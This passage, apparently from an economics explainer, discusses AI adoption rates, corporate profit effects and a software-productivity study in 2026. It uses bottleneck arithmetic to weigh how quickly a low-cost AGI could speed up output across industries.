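According to Ord's figures, GPT-5 already met the $25 condition on software tasks of about 45 minutes but missed it on two-hour tasks. A single threshold also leaves out effects at higher prices. An AGI that cost $100 an hour would fail the test but would still cost half as much as the patent lawyer in the earlier example.

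### Adoption and output in 2026

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to US Census Bureau survey figures discussed in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, August 2026). At that rate, half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five more years for half of all firms to use AI. A firm that reports using AI could be anything from a business where one employee uses a chatbot to one that is largely automated, so the survey is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

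Large companies are moving faster. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) reports that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue are scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profits can understate AI's benefits because competing firms may pass their savings on to customers. Profits can also lag behind adoption while firms pay for new systems and training. Even so, a large effect on costs should have shown up in more companies' accounts.

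A study of software development by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

A bottleneck can explain most of the difference between the increase in coding and the smaller increase in releases. Suppose writing code originally takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and testing, design, approval and other work take the rest. Making coding 2.8 times as fast, an increase of 180%, speeds up releases by about 30%. Instant coding would speed them up by only 56%. The extra code may also be less useful than the earlier code, for example if developers try more ideas and abandon most of them.

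A production bottleneck less easily explains the shortfall in downloads. Users have limited time and may not want 30% more programs, in which case faster releases mostly divide the same audience among more products. Better or cheaper programs could still benefit users without raising downloads.

### Whether whole-job AI would remove the delays

All this evidence comes from systems that do parts of jobs. An AGI could also do the testing, design and paperwork that now delay software releases. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, this other work takes 44%, and waiting for customers, partners and officials takes 20%. AI that only writes code could then make releases at most 1.56 times as fast, while AI that does all the office work could make them up to five times as fast.

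An AGI would also be easier to adopt than a tool. A firm that buys a coding assistant has to decide which tasks to hand over and who will check them, whereas it could put an AI accountant in a human accountant's place and give it the same instructions. If established firms hesitated, new ones with mostly AI staff could compete with them. On this view, the delays of 2026 are evidence about partial automation and would shrink quickly once AI could do whole jobs at a low enough price.

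On the opposing view, many delays have little to do with AI's abilities. A court, a hospital or an insurer may require a responsible person however good the AI is. Customers need time to trust a new supplier, and long contracts tie them to the old one. Factories and power stations take time to build even if the plans are ready in a day. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China's economy grew by about 15% in the fastest year of its catch-up with richer countries, so 30% growth would be twice the fastest recent precedent they cite. They think this is feasible with AI's help, but it is untested.

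A high price could also prolong the delays. Employers have no reason to renegotiate contracts or reorganise a department for an AGI that costs nearly as much as a person, but they and new competitors would have a strong reason to act if it cost a tenth as much. If chips are scarce, the price may not fall even when each copy needs less compute.

Delays will probably be shortest for firms that sell digital services to other firms, because AI can do most of their work and few laws require a person to do it. They will probably be longest in construction, medicine and manufacturing. A very cheap AGI might therefore transform digital services within a year or two while total output still grew slowly, because those other industries would have barely begun to change.
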